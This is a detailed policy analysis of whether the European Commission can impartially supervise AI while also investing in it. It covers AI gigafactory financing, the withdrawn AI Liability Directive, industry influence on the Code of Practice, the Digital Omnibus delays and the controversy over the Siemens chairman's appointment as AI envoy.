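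EU law protects some work inside the Commission from political direction. The head of Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office, may not take instructions from other institutions or bodies when producing certain statistics. OLAF, the Commission's anti-fraud office, also has some independence. Verfassungsblog suggests both as models for DSA enforcement, but says that the Commission could still apply pressure through budgets and appointments, and that the EU treaties give statistics and anti-fraud work a legal footing that platform enforcement lacks. It also considers two alternatives: a new agency, whose powers the Meroni doctrine would limit, and an entirely new independent body.

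Ireland has had a similar argument about its own AI supervisor. In October 2025, according to RTÉ, the government planned to place the national AI office within the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted an independent body with its own budget, a commissioner and technical experts, like the country's data protection authority. According to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence also called for independence and resources in its first interim report, in December 2025. The aim was to prevent conflicts of interest between the state's own use of AI and its support for regulators. In May 2026 the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) told another parliamentary committee that the planned oversight was "insufficiently independent" and short of resources, according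 to IHREC's *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity to promote effective regulation* (2026).

The AI committee went further in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. Its 39 recommendations included a standalone state agency with its own budget and experts, outside the enterprise department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the AI Office of Ireland, which the government's bill sets up, as an independent statutory body. The lower house was due to debate the bill on 24 June, according to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). How independent the body will be in practice depends on who appoints its head and sets its budget.

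The Irish critics objected to putting an AI supervisor in a department responsible for business growth. The EU has done much the same by putting its AI Office in DG CONNECT. The Irish critics could cite a duty of independence in the AI Act, but critics of the AI Office have no such clause to cite. Less is also at stake internationally in the Irish case, because the Irish office will not supervise general-purpose models.

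### The reviews due in 2028 and 2029

The negotiators who put the AI Office inside the Commission also required later reviews of that choice. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate the Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has sufficient powers and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must publish a wider report on the Act that addresses the structure of enforcement and the "possible need for a Union agency" to remedy any shortcomings. It must assess enforcement again by August 2031 and, where appropriate, propose changes, which could include an agency.

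The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, left these dates unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028, the day the evaluation of the Office is due. By then the Commission will have had enforcement powers over AI models for two years, but over models released before August 2025 for only one. It will have almost no experience of enforcing the high-risk rules, though there will be more evidence for the 2029 report.

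The Commission will carry out all these reviews itself. It must take account of findings by Parliament, the Council, the Board and others, but it writes the conclusions. To recommend an agency, it would have to identify shortcomings in its own enforcement and propose giving up some of its powers. Parliament and the Council cannot propose the agency themselves, since EU laws normally begin with a Commission proposal. The Commission must publish the 2029 report, but it need only send the 2028 evaluation to Parliament and the Council.

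Article 112 sets deadlines for the reviews, but the Commission may propose an agency sooner. The plan for a Digital Enforcement Agency appeared in September 2026, almost two years before the first review is due.

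## 2025 and 2026: the Commission as an investor in AI

The Commission's largest AI investment plans came after it had set up the AI Office. In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. That included €20 billion for computing infrastructure, mainly for up to five gigafactories. The €200 billion included private investment that the EU hoped to attract, so it was a target and not a spending commitment.

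Two months later, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) named five areas of work. Four were building more computing capacity, making more data available to developers, getting more companies and public services to use AI, and training and attracting skilled workers. The fifth was the single market and its rules, where the Commission saw a need to "facilitate compliance with the AI Act", especially for smaller companies. The Commission also counted the Act among Europe's strengths, because it said one set of rules for all member countries keeps the market unified and helps people trust AI.

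According to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026), the Commission reviewed its progress a year later. It listed new computing sites and funding calls worth up to €1 billion, a service desk that helps businesses apply the Act, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, its proposal to simplify the AI rules. A supervisor with no promotional duties might well set up a service desk, but it would be less likely to count amendments to its own rules as progress on a growth plan.

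### How much of the money is public

By July 2026, when the tender opened, the plan had grown to seven gigafactories and about €30 billion. Only about €1 billion of that was committed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The EU offers different amounts for two sizes of site, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Each of up to four medium-sized sites can receive €100 million from the EU at first and €400 million more when it expands. Each of up to three large sites can receive twice as much. If all seven go ahead and receive the maximum, the money would come from these sources:

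| Source | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, initial phase | €1 billion | Committed in the current EU budget |
| Member states, initial phase | At least €1 billion | Some governments have yet to complete their budget procedures |
| EU, expansion | €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget after 2027 |
| Member states, expansion | At least €4 billion | Would have to match the EU's contribution |
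| Private investors | About €20 billion | Hoped for |

The EU's firm commitment is therefore about 3% of the advertised total.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the rules for this money. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. Member states must at least match its contribution, and the private consortium pays the rest of the investment and all the running costs. For a site with €3 billion of equipment, the EU could contribute up to €510 million. If member states contributed the same, the consortium would pay the remaining €1.98 billion.

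In the current tender, public buyers promise to buy computing time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The consortium builds the site with its own or borrowed money, and the public buyers pay to use it. A guaranteed customer makes it easier to attract lenders, but BTW Media notes that the Commission has not disclosed how much time the public will buy from each site or at what price. Banks cannot calculate what the guarantee is worth without those figures.

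The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, signed a memorandum with the Commission to help finance the gigafactories. It will advise bidders on making their projects suitable for bank finance and may lend to them itself, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. Sites have to repay loans, so counting loans as public spending would overstate what taxpayers contribute. But the Commission's plan also provides for guarantees from the EU budget, under which taxpayers would bear some of the loss if a site failed.

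### The state of the sites in late 2026

The EU already has 19 AI factories, which combine supercomputers with data, training and support for researchers and start-ups. They are in 16 countries, and 13 smaller "antennas" give other places remote access. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the EU body that runs the factories programme and the gigafactory tender. Its *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) puts the investment in the factories at €2.6 billion. The Commission's better-known figure of €10 billion for 2021 to 2027 also includes other supercomputing infrastructure.

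No gigafactory exists yet. The Commission's informal call for interest drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 member countries, but the formal tender came late. In its 2025 action plan, the Commission promised the tender for the last quarter of that year. Virkkunen later expected it in January or February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories*. It opened on 30 July 2026.

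EuroHPC JU then extended the 12 November deadline. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December, but bidders for medium-sized sites have until 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Eighteen member countries have signed the agreement to buy computing time together.

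Some bidders have announced their plans. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to run one gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Portugal's state development bank is steering a bid for Sines, with up to €200 million of national public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Portugal is also one of the 18 countries buying computing time, so it has overlapping roles, as the Commission does.

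When the tender opened, the Commission wanted the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That looks optimistic for the medium-sized sites, because their bids are due in February 2027 and the winners then have up to 18 months from signing a contract. Even if the sites open on time, they will open around August 2028, the deadline for the Commission to complete its evaluation of the AI Office.

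### Who decides and who owns

The Commission shares the choice of winning consortia with the other members of EuroHPC JU's governing board, which are 38 participating countries and three private members. The board takes advice from independent experts and a financial institution, and EuroHPC JU signs the contracts on behalf of the public buyers. The EIB makes its own lending decisions. Each consortium, led by a company or public body that European owners control, designs, builds and runs its site.

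The Commission still has considerable influence because it proposed the regulation and helps govern EuroHPC JU, whose EU funding can reach €4.12 billion. About half of that comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds the AI Office. Unless the programme grows, spending more of its money on computers will leave less for testing models.

At each site, the Commission will also sit on a public governance body with the countries that fund the site. The consortium will need the body's approval for a change of ultimate ownership or strategic purpose, and before giving a foreign customer access that might raise concerns about the EU's interests or security. The Commission could therefore help decide whether a foreign developer may train a model at a site, and later supervise that model. Article 12b of the regulation, which governs the gigafactories, requires stronger conflict-of-interest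 safeguards for technology suppliers that join a consortium, but none for the Commission's role as supervisor of a site's customers.

The Commission and EuroHPC JU are buying computing time and will not own the machines. The EU gets a share of the site's computing time in proportion to its contribution. If the EU had paid part of the capital cost directly, EuroHPC JU would have owned a corresponding part of the equipment for at least five years.

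In *The AI Gigafactory*, which draws on an expert discussion in Amsterdam, Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026) call the EU a "minority tenant" in infrastructure that uses large sums of public money. They object that private partners will get most of the capacity and the public will have too little control. A small public share lessens the worry about biased enforcement, because the Commission has less to lose if a site fails. The greater public control they recommend would tie the Commission more closely to each site's success or failure.

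### Financial and political stakes

The Commission has little to gain financially from a successful site, because the current tender gives it computing time but no share of the profits. Under the terms in EuroHPC JU's provisional slides from June 2026, public payments would start only after a site passes its acceptance tests, which would limit the loss if a consortium never finishes building.

The EU could acquire a larger financial stake in two ways. If its budget guaranteed a loan, it would lose money when the borrower defaulted. The action plan also suggests that EU-backed investment funds, including those supported through the European Innovation Council Fund, could finance companies that develop new AI models. A fund with shares in a developer would make money when the developer did well and lose some if a safety order delayed an important product. That would be a more serious conflict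 of interest than buying computing time, although the fund, not the officials handling the case, would receive any returns.

The Commission's political stake is larger. Von der Leyen said in her September 2025 State of the Union speech, "We are massively investing in European AI Gigafactories." The Commission promised them in public and then missed its own timetable, so it now has to show results. It also needs member countries and Parliament to approve the EU budget that would provide €4 billion for expansion, and they would have reason to hesitate if the early sites stood half empty.

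AI gigafactories could stand empty for lack of demand. On its *AI Gigafactories* page, the European Commission describes the shortage of computing capacity as a major bottleneck for Europe's competitiveness. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, argues that the Commission seems to treat this shortage as the main obstacle and overlooks demand. The Brussels think tank CEPS accepts that Europe needs more computing power, but *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (CEPS, 2025) warns that more computing power alone will not solve the competitiveness problem. If these critics are right, each site will depend heavily on a few large customers, and acting against one of them will be more awkward for the Commission.

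The Commission's investment could also help it supervise AI. CEPS wants the AI factories to include technical work on AI safety, and the EU could use its share of computing time for research on testing models. A serious accident with a model trained at a co-financed site would embarrass the Commission, so it has a reason to insist on good safety work there. That incentive weakens once officials suspect a breach, because opening a case would also draw attention to the Commission's choice of project.

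### How soon a customer would come under supervision

A training run at a gigafactory could pass the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations within days. Suppose a large site has 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. The site then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second.

Dividing 10^25 by this rate gives 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The assumptions are realistic. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in AI training. A large gigafactory needs at least 100,000 H100 equivalents once it has expanded, and a medium-sized one needs 75,000.

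A developer could pass the threshold with part of a site, or with an unfinished one. The June slides set 40,000 chips as the minimum for a large site's initial phase, and that many could pass the threshold in about a week. The EU's share of a completed site, at most about 17% of its time, could do so in 17 days. JUPITER, the most powerful existing AI factory, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips and would take 12 days if it ran nothing else. A supercomputer has many users, so a single project would normally take longer. Still, any developer that trained at the scale the gigafactories are intended for would soon have systemic-risk duties, and the Commission would supervise it.

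The overlap would be closest for projects that receive free computing time. The regulation allows the EU to give time to European projects developing open frontier models, and EuroHPC JU would choose the projects through a competition. Suppose a start-up wins, trains a model on the EU's share of a site and releases it with a poor risk assessment. The AI Office would have to investigate a project that another EU body, with the Commission on its board, had selected and supplied with computing power. A fine or an order to withdraw the model would also be a setback for the Commission's industrial policy.

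This example shows that the Commission could face a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict would affect its decisions. No gigafactory has opened, so nobody can yet compare how the AI Office treats supported and unsupported developers.

### The American developers

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that these sites have little to do with the companies the Commission mainly supervises. Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American and already train their models in other data centres. The Commission would not lose a gigafactory customer by fining them, and they can't threaten to leave a site they don't use. This reply is strong for now, because a stake in the gigafactories can't explain lenient treatment of the largest American developers. It could, however, lead the Commission to be harsher on foreign rivals of the firms it supports.

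The reply may weaken once the sites open. According to Open Future, the tender allows global companies such as hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers, to act as anchor customers, particularly in the early years. An anchor customer commits to buying a large amount of computing time, which helps cover a site's costs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known hyperscalers, and all three also develop general-purpose models. A European site might depend on their business, even though they would not depend on the site. The Commission would then have a reason to avoid conflict with an American developer, which is the opposite of favouring European firms.

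Bidders must present a plan with a timetable for winning more customers in the European AI industry, which should reduce this dependence if it works. EuroHPC JU has not chosen any consortia yet, so nobody can say how much capacity American companies will buy.

The gigafactories will depend on American hardware. To follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the sites, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Consortia may buy from other suppliers, but CEPS found that the plan relies almost exclusively on Nvidia. The US government can restrict exports of advanced chips, so a dispute over a fine for an American developer could delay the Commission's own projects.

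## 2025 and 2026: whether AI rules were softened for competitiveness

While the Commission planned the gigafactories, it changed several rules that AI companies would have to follow. Critics cite four decisions as signs that it put growth ahead of protection. It withdrew a proposed law on liability, gave large developers close access to the drafting of the Code of Practice, proposed to delay and lighten parts of the AI Act, and appointed the chairman of Siemens as its envoy for industrial AI. The Commission has defended all four decisions.

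None of these decisions concerned a particular company's breach of the rules, so they are only indirect evidence of how the Commission will use its power to fine. They do show how it responds when industry asks for relief.

### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI systems. Claimants usually have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult if only the defendant knows how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed a link between the company's fault and what the system did, unless the company disproved it.

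In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive. At the Paris AI summit that month, Virkkunen promised to implement the AI Act in an innovation-friendly way, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, sees the directive as an early victim of a drive to cut regulation.

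The Commission was still defending the withdrawal in October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", as Soares reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). He said that nobody had expected an agreement soon, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

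His account is plausible, because Parliament and the Council had failed to agree on the proposal in more than two years. But the Commission could have left it pending or rewritten it. The governments' reluctance explains why the directive stalled, and the Commission's new priorities may explain why it gave up on it when it did.

The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. Member countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require claimants to prove fault. However, it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejected. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, also objects that a fine punishes a company without compensating the victim.

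The parties that support von der Leyen in Parliament disagree about reviving the rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In the October debate that Soares covered, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, argued that Europe's developers were already losing ground to foreign rivals, and said that colleagues on the left who wanted more rules lived on a "different planet". Recent incidents involving AI agents have given supporters of the rules another argument. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) notes that these incidents raise the question of who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before it goes on sale.

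The withdrawal also matters for the objection to the Commission's two roles, because it makes the safety of AI in Europe depend more heavily on the Commission's willingness to enforce. A person who sues a company does not need the Commission's permission, and a court can order the company to hand over documents that the AI Office never requested. By making lawsuits easier, the directive would have put some pressure on developers even when the Commission chose not to act. That pressure would have been limited, since the disclosure rules covered high-risk systems and a claimant can sue only after the harm has happened.

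### Developers' access to the drafting of the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, and about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

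In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". The experts who chaired the working groups held separate workshops for model developers. Fifteen of the companies on the reported guest list, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

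About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. According to the groups' sources, those organisations did not receive the minutes either, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform and could react to speakers only with emojis. The organisers held a workshop for civil society after the third draft. One participant said only minor changes were still possible by then.

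Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied the charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. The separate workshops are hard to reconcile with his claim about the channels. But drafters have good reason to ask companies whether a proposed test is technically possible, and such talks do not prove favouritism. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw a possible compromise in which civil society took part, although the AI Act did not require it, and developers got direct access. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

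The evidence that the companies had better access is stronger than the evidence that they changed the text. The most telling example is large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft included among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional, and the drafters made that change in the third draft. The companies may have persuaded them, or the drafters may have had a legal reason. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too.

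Copyright rules also became weaker. The second draft would have prohibited uses of a model that infringe copyright, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

Because the Code is voluntary, developers could threaten not to sign it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative told the two groups. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and it did not sign. Its refusal suggests the drafters did not give the companies everything they wanted. But the Commission wanted large developers to accept the Code, which gave them bargaining power that no writers' association or human rights group had.

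The Commission also faced pressure from Washington. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU sent it a letter opposing the Code and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Code came out in July, about ten weeks late, but the Commission did not postpone the duties on model providers, which began to apply in August 2025.

### Consultants and scientific advisers

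The Commission hired three organisations to support the drafting of the Code: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and CEPS, the think tank that later criticised the gigafactory plan. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant Copilot in French companies and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while it was working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and works closely with several American developers. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

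Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, about the Commission's hiring of Wavestone and Intellera. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission's tender documents excluded bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

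The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the consultants did. According to insiders, they organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising gives some influence, because a summary can weaken or omit an objection, but the 13 experts remained responsible for the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that ties to technology firms do not automatically create a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement could be politically problematic, though not illegal. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the conflict was.

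The AI Act is stricter about the scientific panel, a body of experts that supports enforcement and helps to classify systemic risks. Its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks, and asked it to scrutinise every candidate carefully. The letter added that developers could challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a recent medicines case. It predates the panel, so it does not assess the experts the Commission later chose.

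### What survived in the final safety chapter

The final Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters kept the four dangers that providers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They did not restore discrimination to that list, but they told providers to look for further systemic risks and to consider fundamental rights when doing so.

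The requirement for independent external testing also remained, with exceptions. A provider can skip it if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Because there are few such evaluators, the second exception could become a loophole.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final safety and security chapter has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, but this weakened some of them. For example, the draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, which the final text lists as one of several signs of a healthy attitude to risk within a company.

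That passage belongs to Commitment 8, which still demands a lot of providers. They must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. In October 2026, the European Commission's DG CONNECT published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a detailed checklist for this commitment. This suggests that the department did not want the commitment to remain vague.

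The Code may also fall short of the Act on energy data. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, including during development, while the Code seems to excuse them in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked it to clarify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). In October 2026 she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

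Overall, the drafters weakened the provisions on copyright and discrimination more than those on catastrophic risks. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider package on digital rules. In *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the package aims to reduce administrative burdens and make the EU more competitive in technology.

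The main change was a delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause in applying the Act, but four months later the Commission proposed one for these systems. The practical reason was that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Under the proposal, the rules would have applied some months after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available, with a final deadline in case it never did. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead, so the Commission cannot decide when the rules start.

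| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including systemic-risk models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged | Commission |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | August 2026 | December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | National authorities |

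Other amendments also help companies. Some categories of business face lighter requirements, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies also have more freedom under the law to process personal data when checking systems for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Machinery manufacturers no longer have to satisfy overlapping safety rules.

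The Omnibus made the law stricter in one respect, by banning AI tools that create fake nude images of people and the use of AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* finds that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remain intact. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise warns companies against treating the amendments as a broad pause.

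Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl see the wider digital package as largely the product of lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A resemblance between lobbying papers and a proposal supports that view but does not prove it, because late standards would also have been a problem for hospitals and small software companies. The delay also postpones protection for people without lobbyists in Brussels, such as job applicants screened by automated systems.

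Critics also objected that the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, its usual study of a proposal's likely effects. It published a more limited staff document and described the amendments as targeted and technical. That description suits the machinery rules better than a 16-month delay to safeguards in hiring and policing. An assessment might have shown how much companies would save and how many people would go without protection during the delay.

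The Ombudsman has criticised this practice in a different case. Eight civil society organisations complained that the Commission had proposed simplifying its corporate sustainability laws without an impact assessment or a public consultation, Euronews (2025) reported. She found maladministration and issued a recommendation in November 2025, six days after the Commission presented the AI proposal. She closed the case in June 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's failure to comply with its 'Better regulation guidelines'* (2025). Her finding did not cover the AI proposal, but it suggests that the Commission's haste there may be part of a pattern.

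### How governments limited the AI Office's new powers

The Commission used the Omnibus both to loosen rules and to extend the AI Office's supervision to systems such as chatbots. Italy, Germany and other countries resisted the extension because they feared losing control over regulation at home. They asked for narrower powers, a clearer division of responsibility and exceptions for sensitive areas, as Bertuzzi reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (2026).

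During the negotiations, member countries, not the Commission, removed from the draft a duty for the AI Office to act on suspected violations. The Council's first compromise text required the office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The second only allowed it to launch an investigation, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The change matters to the dispute over the Commission's two roles because a duty to act would have made it harder for the Commission to shelve a case quietly.

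In the same compromise, the governments left the Office free to decide whether to open an investigation but gave it stronger powers in those it does open. Inspectors would have access to premises, documents, employees and data, much as they do in competition cases. A company could ignore a simple request for information but would risk a fine if it replied with distorted data.

The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it later that month, according to the EUbusiness report *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments took effect on 27 July. Both institutions therefore share responsibility for the delay, though the Commission wrote the proposal and could have asked for a shorter delay.

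The Commission has since drafted procedural rules for using its wider powers. Under the October 2026 draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the AI Office's five-year deadline for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). This would make it harder for companies to escape a penalty by dragging out a case. The Commission was therefore postponing some duties at almost the same time as it was strengthening its ability to punish breaches of others.

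### The Siemens chairman as AI envoy

On 3 June 2026, less than four weeks after the Omnibus deal, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its first special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe, a Danish businessman, chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens. He advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen on speeding up the use of AI in European industry, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027.

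Haeck noted in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026) that Siemens had just helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules. Four NGOs that called for Snabe's removal as AI envoy said in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) that Siemens had lobbied to take AI in sectors with their own product laws out of the AI Act. The machinery amendment gave industry part of what Siemens wanted.

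The NGOs listed other interests. Company filings showed that Snabe still owned shares worth over $4 million in C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. He sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres, and held a significant amount of its securities. He was also on the board of Temasek, an investment fund with holdings in Amazon and Nvidia. His mandate as envoy includes AI infrastructure and data centres.

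The Commission answered that Snabe would suspend his membership of several boards, including the advisory boards of C3.ai and Google Cloud. It also announced safeguards for after he leaves the post, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). He could remain chairman of Siemens. A spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but withheld the details on data protection grounds, as Cuomo reported in *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (2026). The Commission added that the AI Act was already law and that Snabe would work only on innovation, not on legislation or regulation.

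This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because Snabe is to write a report with recommendations on industrial AI, and anyone who asks manufacturers what holds them back will hear about regulation. Suspending an advisory role also does not affect any shares he holds. On the other hand, someone who has run large industrial companies knows a lot about why factories adopt new technology slowly, and an adviser cannot open or close a case. His tie to Siemens is relevant mostly to product rules, which national authorities supervise. The suspended role at Google Cloud is closer to the AI Office's work, because Google develops AI models classed as posing systemic risk.

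Euronews reported that 41 centre-left members of Parliament had asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and its assessment of the conflict of interest. Regnier replied that the Commission was fully behind the AI Act and that the adviser "is there for the other side", meaning innovation. The reply distinguished the Commission's roles as regulator and promoter of AI, both of which come under Virkkunen.

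The appointment has precedents. In 2024 von der Leyen chose Markus Pieper, a member of her own party, as envoy for small businesses and had to withdraw the appointment after a backlash. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to address concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who was then advising its president.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Snabe's appointment on 10 September 2026, when the four NGOs had still received no reply to their letter, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026). The Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists the issues as the handling of conflicts of interest and a lack of openness.

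Replacing Snabe would not change the Commission's two roles, but the affair shows how the Commission handles conflicts of interest. It asked the public to trust safeguards that it would not describe. If it said that it had separated its supervision of AI models from its industrial policy, outsiders would again have to trust it without knowing the details.

### High-risk products and frontier models

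The Omnibus came into force six days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council could have postponed that power in the same text, as the US government and parts of the industry would have liked, but they kept the original date. The Commission began enforcing the safety duties on frontier models on 2 August 2026.

Critics therefore have a much better case about high-risk systems than about frontier models. Job applicants and borrowers will wait 16 months longer for protections the EU had already adopted, and the Commission proposed this delay partly to help companies compete. But the delay is not evidence that the Commission will tolerate a dangerous model, because the rules for frontier models apply to different companies and are mostly enforced by different authorities. The safety chapter of the Code also suggests that the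 Commission will not, since the chapter kept its main requirements through drafting.

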